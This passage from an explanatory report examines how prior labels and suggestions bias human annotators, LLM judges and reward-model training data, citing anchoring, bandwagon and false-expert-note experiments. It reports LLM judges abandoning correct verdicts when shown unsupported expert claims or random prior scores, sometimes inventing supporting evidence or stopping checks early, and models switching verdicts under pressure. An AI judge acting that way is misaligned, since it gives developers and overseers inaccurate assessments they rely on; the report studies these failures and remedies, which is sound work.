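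The ICML result doesn't contradict the experiment with invented scores. The ICML reviewers had all submitted their own reviews and could read everyone else's before the discussion began, so the order of speaking gave them little new information. Their scores converged in both groups. The standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth, from 1.1, while the average score hardly changed. The trial shows that it mattered little who spoke first, but reviewers may still have influenced one another.

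### Second coders and adjudicators

Survey organisations turn answers such as "I do the books at a garage" into occupation codes, and they often have a second person check the first coder's work. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the first code and approves or changes it. In independent verification, a second coder works from the answer alone, and someone then settles any differences between the two codes.

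Dependent verification may lead verifiers to approve codes they would never have chosen themselves. To explain why, Beck and colleagues summarise a 2012 framework by Lars Lyberg and colleagues. Verifiers try to save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb, and may trust a code because they like or trust its source. They also expect to find logic rather than randomness, so a verifier who sees an odd code may assume there was a reason for it.

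These principles explain why errors survive but not how many do. The pathology experiment described earlier is a rough comparison, with a computer as the first coder. The experts kept most of the computer's false marks but rarely made the same mistakes when working alone, so independent verification would have exposed most of those errors. On the continuous grading scale, they did about as badly without the computer's help, so hiding the first grade would have made little difference.

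Independent coding can leave fewer errors than dependent verification, but it takes more work. Suppose the first coder gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and a dependent verifier catches half of these errors, leaving 50. An equally accurate second coder, whose errors are unrelated to the first coder's, would get about 10 of the same answers wrong. If the two choose the same wrong code in half of those cases, comparing their codes exposes 95 of the first coder's 100 errors. But it also produces 185 disagreements for an adjudicator to settle. If the adjudicator gets a tenth of them wrong, about 24 errors remain. Annotators also spend more time on independent labelling. In the Australian project on patient records, separate labelling took about 50% longer than labelling followed by review.

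Adjudicators in labelling projects usually see the earlier labels, because their job is to choose between them. Two conflicting labels can't both pull the adjudicator the same way, but they may keep the adjudicator from considering a third option. Berzak and colleagues hid who or what had produced each label when their fifth student compared three versions of each sentence. Hiding the source prevents adjudicators from favouring a senior colleague or a trusted program, though not from siding with a visible majority.

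Some projects ask annotators to discuss their disagreements instead. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Timothy Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between reviewers from different pairs. The pairs apparently reached consensus without getting closer to a common standard, much as different songs became hits in each world of the music experiment.

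How far an adjudicator should defer to earlier labels depends on whether the annotators saw one another's work. Suppose five annotators, each right 70% of the time, all label a comment a violation, and an adjudicator who is right 90% of the time thinks it is harmless. If the five worked separately, the comment is still 88% likely to be a violation, and the adjudicator should accept their label. If they worked in sequence and each saw the earlier labels, as in the cascade model, the probability is only 25%, and the adjudicator should overrule all five. The data file looks the same in both cases unless the project recorded what each annotator saw.

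## Language models as judges when shown other verdicts

An LLM judge is a language model used as a rater. Its prompt contains a task, an answer and a rubric, and the model generates a score, often with a short explanation. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers and the model picks the better one. Developers use LLM judges to compare models, filter content, decide whether a draft needs another revision, and produce training data.

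A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless a developer adds some form of memory, so an earlier verdict can influence it only if that verdict is in the text it is processing. This is common. Suppose a judge gives a summary 3.2 out of 5 and the program asks another model to revise the summary. The prompt for the second judgment may include the attempt number and the prior score. In other systems, a cheap model screens the work first and passes its label to a better one. Judges on a panel may see each other's votes, and models in a debate read each other's verdicts before giving their own.

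Earlier scores can also affect later ones within a single reply. A judge that scores a text for coherence and then for fluency has the first score in its context when it generates the second. According to *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025), Stureborg and colleagues found that earlier ratings can influence later ones in such tasks. Five scores from one reply may therefore contain much less information than five separate judgments. Some correlation between the scores is legitimate, since a well-written text is often both coherent and fluent. Scoring each criterion in its own call would show how much of the correlation remains without the earlier scores.

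### Claimed majorities

The first large tests of LLM judges covered bandwagon bias, a shift toward a verdict that others are said to hold. Koo and colleagues (2024) tested it and five other biases in CoBBLEr, and found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. Ye and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of twelve biases, called CALM, and used it to test judges including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Its bandwagon test adds a sentence to the prompt claiming that, for example, 90% of people prefer the worse of two answers. Even strong judges showed several of the twelve biases.

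*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) repeated nine of CALM's tests with newer models, including seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text, and most are language models that developers have retrained for this purpose.

Lukassen and colleagues also fixed a weakness in how CALM measures bias. A judge may give a different verdict when it receives the same prompt again, and CALM's measure counts such chance changes as bias. To correct for this, they sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the chance changes. They counted a judge as biased only if the 95% confidence interval for the remaining changes lay entirely above 5% of verdicts.

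By this standard, none of the five LLM judges from 2026 had a bandwagon bias, but five of the eight typed decision models did. The most direct comparison is between Qwen3.8-27B, an open model tested as an LLM judge, and two typed decision models built on it, Perplexity Decider and Clef. A claimed majority changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, too few to meet the standard, compared with 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef. A judge built from a language model that resists a claimed majority therefore may not resist one itself. The cause could be the retraining, the different form of the request, or the explanation that the LLM judges, unlike the typed models, wrote before the verdict.

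The typed models' least confident verdicts were the easiest to change. Across most of the tests, irrelevant cues reversed 30% of verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In the bandwagon test and three others, the cue left the typical typed model's verdict unchanged but moved its probability by more than 10 percentage points on 19 to 24% of the prompts. A count of reversed verdicts misses these shifts, which matter if a developer uses the probability as a score in training.

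A panel of different models may not solve the problem, because the typed models and the 2026 LLM judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

### A low score from an earlier attempt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a judge's prompt contains a leftover score, a more ordinary cue than an invented majority. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional answers, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance.

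Each judge scored the same answers under three conditions. The first prompt gave no history, the second called the answer a revision, and the third called it a revision and added an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers presented the prior score as genuine, but they drew it at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was unrelated to the answer's quality. They tested four settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, and made 100 calls for each combination of model, answer, condition and temperature. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

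The table compares the prompt containing a prior score with the one that had no history.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of answers accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
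| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for all eight models, and the 95% interval excluded zero for all but Llama-3.1-8B. The intervals reflect how much the result depends on the choice of answers, and with only 20 answers they can be wide, as with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's interval of −1.14 to −0.25. Scores fell least for code review, by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of task. Larger models were not consistently less affected, since among the three Llama models, scores fell most for the smallest and least for the middle one.

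The drop in acceptance could make an early mistake persist. If a judge wrongly rejects a good answer, the next prompt includes a low prior score, which makes another rejection more likely. The program may then keep revising an answer that was good enough from the start.

These results show that the judgments depended on the history, but they do not isolate the effect of the prior score, because the prompt that included it also had an attempt number and a different layout. Every prior score was below the acceptance mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high prior score would raise new ones.

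#### A threshold rather than a pull

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's scores for one piece of creative writing. The average was 5.00 without history, 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision and 4.36 when it included a prior score. The probability that the score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%. This probability was practically the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9.

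The researchers call this pattern threshold-like because the response depends on whether a history is shown rather than on the size of the number. This is possibly because any score below 4 implies that the earlier version failed, so 1.0 and 3.9 lead to the same suspicion. In similar tests, Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted.

The pattern didn't hold for every answer, even with GPT-4.1. Its score for one summary, which the researchers used to test remedies, rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the prior score. The anchoring index measures this kind of proportional effect in people.

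#### Two remedies

On that summary, Kapetanovic and colleagues tried asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step through each criterion and warning it to disregard prior scores and revision history.

| Instruction | Score without history | Score with a prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

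Neither instruction reduced the total effect. The warning did stop the score from rising with the prior score, so an experimenter who compared only high and low prior scores would have found an anchoring index of about zero and concluded that the warning worked. To detect the loss of almost half a point, the experimenter would also have needed a comparison with a prompt that has no history.

The warning did better on real data. The researchers took 441 commercial messages that people had labelled as compliant with a messaging policy, drifting from it or prohibited. An older Llama model had also classified the messages, and GPT-4.1 then classified them again. Of the 222 messages the older model had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without seeing the earlier label and 11.3% after seeing it. Showing the label therefore blocked 23 of the 48 corrections (48%).

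For the 219 messages the older model had got right, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the supplied label on 10.2% of the messages it had classified correctly without one. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included a wrong label, and GPT-4.1 switched on only 4.3% of the messages it had classified correctly. Despite seeing the earlier label, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of errors with the warning, up from 11.3% without it. Step-by-step reasoning produced the same increase, but it lowered accuracy on the other group of messages even when no label was shown.

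The copying rate defined earlier was much higher for the older model's wrong labels than for randomly chosen ones. GPT-4.1 gave the older model's wrong label 65.8% of the time without seeing it and 81.5% of the time when it saw it, a copying rate of 0.46. For the randomly chosen wrong labels, the share rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, a copying rate of 0.08. The older model's mistakes were probably more plausible, and the messages it mislabeled were probably harder. An experiment that plants random errors may therefore underestimate how often a judge follows the errors of an actual first-pass screen.

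### Judges that can check the work

Access to evidence should help a judge resist a wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and open files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The tasks ranged from fixing software to checking claims on the web, and automatic tests supplied the correct verdicts. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

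Each judge examined an agent's work three times without any outside opinion, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the procedure, telling the judge in a note, without evidence, that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned some correct verdicts for every judge on all five datasets, and as many as 40% in the worst case. Even a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%. Some borderline verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun anyway, although taking the majority of three reduces this.

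In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. With the false note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

To find out how the judges went wrong, Brown and colleagues had three language models compare the records of each overturned verdict with and without the note, and sort the failures into three types:

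- In over-trust, the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then gave the verdict in the note.
- In hallucination, it invented evidence or a requirement that supported the note.
- In under-investigation, it stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the overturned verdicts for one Claude judge and 75% for the other, while the two open models' failures were spread across all three types. Opus 4.7, one of the models that sorted the failures, was also one of the judges under study. The sorting also relies on what the judges wrote, and Brown and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning often differs from what determined its answer. A correct conclusion in the text therefore doesn't prove that the note influenced the judge only afterwards.

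The more checking steps the Claude judges took, the more often the note overturned their verdict, whereas the open models' verdicts were overturned less often when they took more steps. Both correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.27 in size. Difficult cases may take more steps and also be easier to overturn, so the Claude result doesn't show that extra checking does harm.

The researchers varied the wording of the note in a related task, where Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error an agent had made. Asserting an error in the note influenced the judge much more than asking it to check for one. Confident wording and a more credible source also increased the effect, which was largest when the note was attributed to a supposed expert and smallest when it was attributed to an earlier LLM judge. A note that named a source without asserting anything had no more effect than an irrelevant note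 of the same length.

This may help explain why current LLM judges resisted claims about what most people prefer but were swayed by expert notes. Those claims referred to an anonymous crowd that may not have checked anything, while the note was worded as a confident expert review. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so the wording is only one possible reason for the difference.

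On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of software repairs. Brown and colleagues suggest that a passing test is harder to dismiss than weaker evidence, and that the models may have seen this widely used benchmark in training.

### Inside the model

The results so far look much like anchoring and conformity in people. In Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o made factual estimates with a high or a low hint, and their answers differed in the direction of the hints in all but 11 of 162 comparisons. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), six image-scoring models scored 700 images that each contained a number from 0 to 10. The number accounted for between 18% and 77% of the variation in a model's scores.

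Language models may respond to anchors as people do, but through a different process. Valencia-Clavijo repeated the wheel-of-fortune question about African countries with small open models and measured the probability they gave to every answer from 0 to 100%. Across this and other questions, Valencia-Clavijo found that higher anchors usually shifted probability toward higher answers, but explicitly does not claim that the models use human mental processes. Language models learn from text in which numbers are often repeated nearby, and this alone might produce a shift without any gradual adjustment or search for supporting facts.

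Researchers can examine a model's internal computations much more directly than a person's. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four Qwen and Llama models 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. A sentence before each question mentioned a number from a slot machine. A matching prompt had a string of X's in place of the number.

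The nine possible answers ran from the low anchor to the high one, so the reported shifts can be converted into anchoring indices of about 0.34 for the Qwen model trained to follow instructions and 0.09 for its Llama counterpart. The Qwen index is close to the 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment, but the models could not choose an answer outside the anchors.

Owusu and colleagues then looked for the connections that carry the anchor's influence. They ran the prompt without the number, kept the activity of selected connections, and replaced the rest with the activity from the prompt with the number. If the model still favoured the correct answer as strongly as before the replacement, the selected connections were enough to carry the difference. The results were scored on a measure that approaches 1 when a small selection is enough. With the more refined version of each method, connections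 between components scored 0.92 to 0.97 and the components themselves scored 0.60 to 0.71. The influence therefore doesn't seem to come from a single faulty part that a developer could remove.

Within each model, high and low anchors worked through closely related connections, but these were mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) had located the effect in relatively early layers, which fits only the Llama result. Training a model to follow instructions also changed which connections mattered most. All four models have only seven or eight billion parameters and chose an answer without writing any reasoning, so large judges may work differently.

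A model's resistance to anchors may depend more on its confidence than on whether it is right. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models*, found that confident models resisted anchors as well when they were wrong as when they were right. This agrees with the results for the typed decision models, which mostly changed verdicts they had been unsure of. A judge's resistance to outside opinions is therefore poor evidence that its own verdict is correct.

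Some newer models seem to be little affected by obviously arbitrary numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presented the same numbers either as the output of a random generator or as figures from a reliable source. The random numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of 0.95 on a logarithmic scale, which means that it almost copied them. However, GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions without a hint. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 test by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

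Jhang also tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. This helped Qwen3-8B, lowering its index for random numbers to 0.34, but made gpt-oss-120b worse, raising its index from 0.04 to 0.20.

### When an earlier verdict deserves weight

The false notes and random scores in these experiments contained no information about the work, but the judges had no way to detect this, and real verdicts are usually informative. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that prior scores can help human raters when individual ratings are noisy. Brown and colleagues argue that judges should weigh earlier verdicts against the evidence instead of ignoring them.

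The experiment with tool-using judges supports this argument. Sonnet 4.6 followed true notes more often than false ones. A note with the right verdict corrected it in 30% of the cases it had got wrong without a note, while a false note overturned 18% of the verdicts it had got right. In about a third of the corrections across the experiment, the judge made a useful check that it had skipped before.

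Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. One was a warning in the prompt that earlier reviews might be unreliable, and another required the judge to cite evidence for each criterion. The third was a set of checking rules derived from the judge's past runs, and the fourth was a second pass that overturned a verdict of failure if the judge had cited no specific fault.

Whether a remedy helps depends on how accurate the notes are. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time by itself, an earlier reviewer's errors are independent of the judge's, and real notes have the same effect as those in the experiment. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time, 37 of every 100 contradicting notes are right, according to the formula for disagreements at the beginning of the report. The last three columns give the resulting change in correct verdicts per 100 contradicting notes.

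| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Reviewer right 50% of the time | Reviewer right 70% | Reviewer right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −8 | 0 | +15 |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | −2 | +1 | +7 |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% | −9 | −3 | +8 |
| Checking rules | 8% | 13% | −4 | 0 | +7 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −7 | +1 | +15 |

Of these remedies, the warning works best when the reviewer is no more accurate than a coin toss, but it loses about half the benefit of a good reviewer. Its effect may be smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

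Without a remedy, the judge is influenced too much by the poor reviewer and too little by the good one. Ignoring every note from the coin-tossing reviewer would avoid losing eight correct verdicts. Accepting every contradicting note from the reviewer who is right 90% of the time would gain 38 correct verdicts instead of 15.

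## Preference labels made with a model's help

A developer who doesn't trust a language model to judge answers alone can use it to help people judge them. Suppose a rater is choosing the better of two chatbot answers to a programming question. The screen may list bugs that a model reported in each answer, or mark the answer that the model scored higher. The rater may also consult a chatbot in another window, with or without permission. Afterward, a program may discard the rater's label because it differs from a model's choice.

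In each case, a model influences the preference labels. Its biases can carry over to the reward model trained on those labels, and from there to a chatbot's answers.

### From the label to the reward model

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference between two scores into a probability. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, then

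P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the scores so that the probabilities best fit the recorded choices. If 60% of a large group of raters choose A, the best fit is a difference in scores of ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41.

Now suppose that the screen suggests a winner and that raters copy the suggestion with probability a. Let s be 1 if the suggestion is A and 0 if it is B. The probability that a rater records a preference for A becomes

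(1 − a)σ(r_A − r_B) + a·s

The table shows the result when 60% of unaided raters prefer A and the copying rate is 0.3.

| Suggested winner | Share recorded for A | Score difference the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +0.41 |
| Always A | 72% | +0.94 |
| Always B | 42% | −0.32 |
| A or B at random | 57% | +0.28 |

When the screen always suggests B, the recorded majority switches from A to B, and the reward model learns to score B higher. At this copying rate, consistently suggesting the less popular response reverses any majority smaller than about 71%. Random suggestions only weaken the recorded preference. Suggestions that agree with the majority exaggerate it, so the reward model learns a fairly strong preference where annotators had only a slight one.

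Most projects collect only one or a few labels per pair, and the reward model learns from features that many pairs share. Suppose raters don't care about length, but the assisting model always suggests the longer answer. At a copying rate of 0.3, raters choose the longer answer 65% of the time, and the reward model can learn a bonus of 0.62 for length. A chatbot trained on its scores would tend to write longer answers.

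The reward model can't separate copying from real preference, because its training data contain only the two answers and the recorded choice. If 42% of the recorded choices are for A, it could be that 42% of raters prefer A and nobody copied, that 60% prefer A and raters copied the suggestion of B 30% of the time, or that 84% prefer A and raters copied it half the time.

A developer can tell these cases apart by randomly varying the suggestion. In the example, A's share is 72% when the screen suggests A and 42% when it suggests B. The difference, 30 percentage points, is the copying rate, and dividing 42% by the remaining 70% gives the original 60%. This assumes that raters copy both suggestions equally often. Without randomisation, a log of what each rater saw identifies only the labels that a suggestion could have influenced. If the model suggested B because B was better, many raters would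 have chosen B anyway.

### Critiques beside the answers

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied a less direct form of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to list the flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Some participants worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a language model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted.

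Participants found the planted flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of the submitted critiques valid in both groups, 71% with help and 73% without. But participants with help submitted more critiques, so they probably raised more false alarms too. The published averages imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

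Two summaries of the same story illustrate how critiques might affect ratings. One summary says the narrator looks for a coworker at a "court", although the two work at a golf course. A participant working alone gave it the top rating of 7, while another, who saw a critique pointing out the mistake, gave it a 5. For the other summary, the participant with help adopted only a vague complaint about extraneous information and gave a 6, while the one working alone objected to a specific detail and gave a 4. Different people gave the ratings with and without critiques, so the critiques may not explain the differences.

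The critiques also lowered ratings overall. Without critiques, participants found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques, they found fault with 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9. If raters are comparing two answers, the one with more or harsher critiques will presumably tend to lose, so critiques can have the effect of suggesting a winner even if they don't name one.

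Saunders and colleagues had first tested critiques on comparisons, the task closest to ordinary preference labelling. They treated the judgment of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the margin of error. Raters did become faster. This way of measuring accuracy may have hidden some of the benefit, because it would have marked raters wrong for acting on a critique that revealed a flaw most of the five had missed.

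OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code. These reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's training data, reported a median of five years of Python experience, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did when working alone.

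When contractors worked with CriticGPT, the review form came pre-filled with its comments. Contractors often deleted these comments or left them unchanged, but less often reworded them or added their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by contractors working alone, but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews. The contractors therefore removed some of CriticGPT's false alarms and accepted others.

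McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who could see the critique reviewed the answer, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters substantially lowered the ratings of only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

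The gap between 6% and 24% overstates the effect of seeing a critique, because the higher figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, including all those that an unaided second rater would have downgraded, then unaided raters would have downgraded 24% of the flagged answers too. To measure the effect of seeing a critique, the researchers would have had to show the same flagged answers to some raters with the critique and to others without it.

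More accurate reviews don't guarantee a better chatbot. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but add others, and that consistent biases in the labels could harm training. An ideal test would be to train one chatbot on labels made with critiques and another on labels made without them, but they considered this too expensive.

### A suggested winner

Raters in the OpenAI experiments did not see a suggested winner, so those experiments provide no value for a in the formula. The 0.3 in the example is an assumption. It is low compared with copying rates in some other tasks, and less than half the 66 to 78% for false marks in the pathology experiment.

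Applying those rates to preferences is an inference, and the true rates could be higher or lower. Raters choosing between two acceptable answers usually have no reference to check, which gives them less reason to reject a suggestion. But they may like or dislike an answer immediately, whereas recognising a dividing cell takes training.

### Tools and filters in a large preference dataset

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train reward models. Models influenced the labels at several stages. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled or filtered the rest.

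Language models described each pair before an annotator saw it. The description included the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, the qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for judging that pair. Such a guideline can favour one answer without naming it. For example, if it includes thorough detail as a criterion, the longer answer has an advantage.

The project's rules for what the paper calls "human annotation" also let annotators use search engines, general chatbots, and models specialised in subjects such as mathematics. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine, and they tested code by having a language model run it. They were not allowed to rely entirely on a model, and they remained responsible for the final choice.

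Language models also checked many of the objective pairs in advance to save time, marking each answer correct or incorrect. If only one answer in a pair was marked correct, this amounted to a suggested winner. Annotators still generally read the answers and spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. Ten seconds may be enough to spot an obvious failure, but not to check a long answer independently.

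The help seems to have improved the reward models. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs, each with a different amount of help, and used each set to improve a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the descriptions written by language models | 72.1 | +1.1 |
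| The full procedure, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before relabelling differed by at most 0.6 points, so differences between the sets probably don't explain the advantage of the full procedure. But the experiment can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of search engines or clearer instructions. The average combines tests of correctness with tests of what people prefer, so better fact-checking could raise it even if the labels represented people's tastes less well.

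In another comparison, human filtering of the data raised the score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. This suggests that the annotators did more than copy, since copying the same models' verdicts should have produced a similarly small gain. However, the chatbots they consulted, with search results and working code, may have given better answers than the models that filtered the data alone.

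Liu and colleagues also report how often different labelling methods reproduced the full procedure's labels. On objective pairs, annotators without language models matched those labels 81% of the time, and language models guided by similar examples from the human-checked data matched them 93% of the time. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence for combining people and models. But annotators in the full procedure could also use language models, so the comparison probably favours methods that use them.

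Models can change the data even when no rater sees a suggestion. In the project's last stage, which involved no annotators, a program kept pairs whose existing label agreed with a reward model and had language models decide many of the others. Suppose that among 100 labels on similar pairs, 60 favour a concise answer and 40 a detailed one. If a filter discards half of the labels for the concise answer because a reward model scores it lower, 30 of them remain, and the concise answer's share falls from 60% to 43%. This is nearly the same reversal as in the copying example, even though the raters saw no suggestions.

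The discarded labels may be wrong. When Liu and colleagues reversed some of them and added those pairs to the training data, the average benchmark score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. By the standard of those benchmarks, many of the discarded labels were mistakes. This doesn't show that the filter was fair to unusual but sincere preferences, because a benchmark may count those as mistakes too.

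### Undisclosed help

Skywork AI's written rules told annotators which tools they could use, but crowdworkers may use a chatbot without telling anyone, since finishing faster can increase their income. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, shorten research abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

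That estimate is from 2023 and concerns writing, which a chatbot can do almost entirely. Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear how far the result applies to tasks less suited to chatbots. A worker comparing two answers saves less effort by pasting them into a chatbot, but is also harder to catch, because the worker's judgment may be a single click, which leaves no text for a program to classify and few keystrokes to examine.

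If 40% of raters secretly adopted a chatbot's choice and the rest judged alone, a 60% preference for A would fall to 36% whenever the chatbot favoured B. The developer would have no log of these suggestions and might use the labels as an unaided control group. Having several raters label the same pair would not solve the problem if many of them consulted the same chatbot.

### How firmly raters hold their preferences

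A suggestion can more easily sway raters who have no firm opinion. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone reverses a preference they have just expressed. People often fail to notice such reversals, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, participants chose between photographs of faces, experimenters swapped some of their choices, and participants immediately noticed only 13% of the swaps.

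In an experiment by Wu, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. Four times per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it, and they had to explain why it was better. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did.

In one case, a participant compared two chatbot answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised that answer for its specific and accurate information.

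Participants probably noticed more swaps than the experiment counted. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written explanation mentioned it, and some participants may have assumed a technical fault or kept quiet. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations that didn't mention the swap still referred to the answer the person had originally chosen.

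The swap also came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a suggestion shown beforehand. It does suggest that many of these preferences were weak or quickly forgotten, and weak preferences are probably easier to influence.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of the preference labels used in reinforcement learning from human feedback express stable preferences, while others are improvised or come from people who have no preference. In two datasets, removing the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent reversed the majority's decision on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This result concerns inconsistency rather than suggested labels, and the remaining annotators may also have differed in their values.

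The effect of a suggestion can depend on how many raters have a firm preference. Suppose 60 of 100 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. If none of them copies, suggesting B changes nothing. Now suppose 20 firmly prefer A and the other 80 have no preference and choose at random. Without suggestions, A's share is again about 60%, but if the 80 follow the suggestion, it falls to 20%. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same scores to the labels made without suggestions in both cases, so those scores don't show how easily a suggestion could change the result.

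Wu also trained reward models on data from HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 pairs, after a program had reversed some of the preferences. Reversing labels at random has the same average effect as copying random suggestions twice as often. For example, reversing 15% of the labels turns a 60% preference into 57%, as does copying random suggestions for 30% of the pairs (last row of the first table).

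For a small reward model, the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. These error rates correspond to copying random suggestions about 33% and 65% of the time. But with 10% of labels reversed, accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the score difference shrinks.

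The damage was much greater when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences. This nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. An average copying rate may understate the harm if raters copy mainly when they find the choice difficult. But the test was harsher than ordinary copying because it reversed every close pair.

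Using language models as raters may not help either. Wu had 15 models choose an answer and explain why, then told them the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. Among the 13 models with a valid test, the median switching rate was 91%. Unlike the majority claims in the previous section, Wu's message directly urged the models to change their verdicts.

### When the shift is a correction

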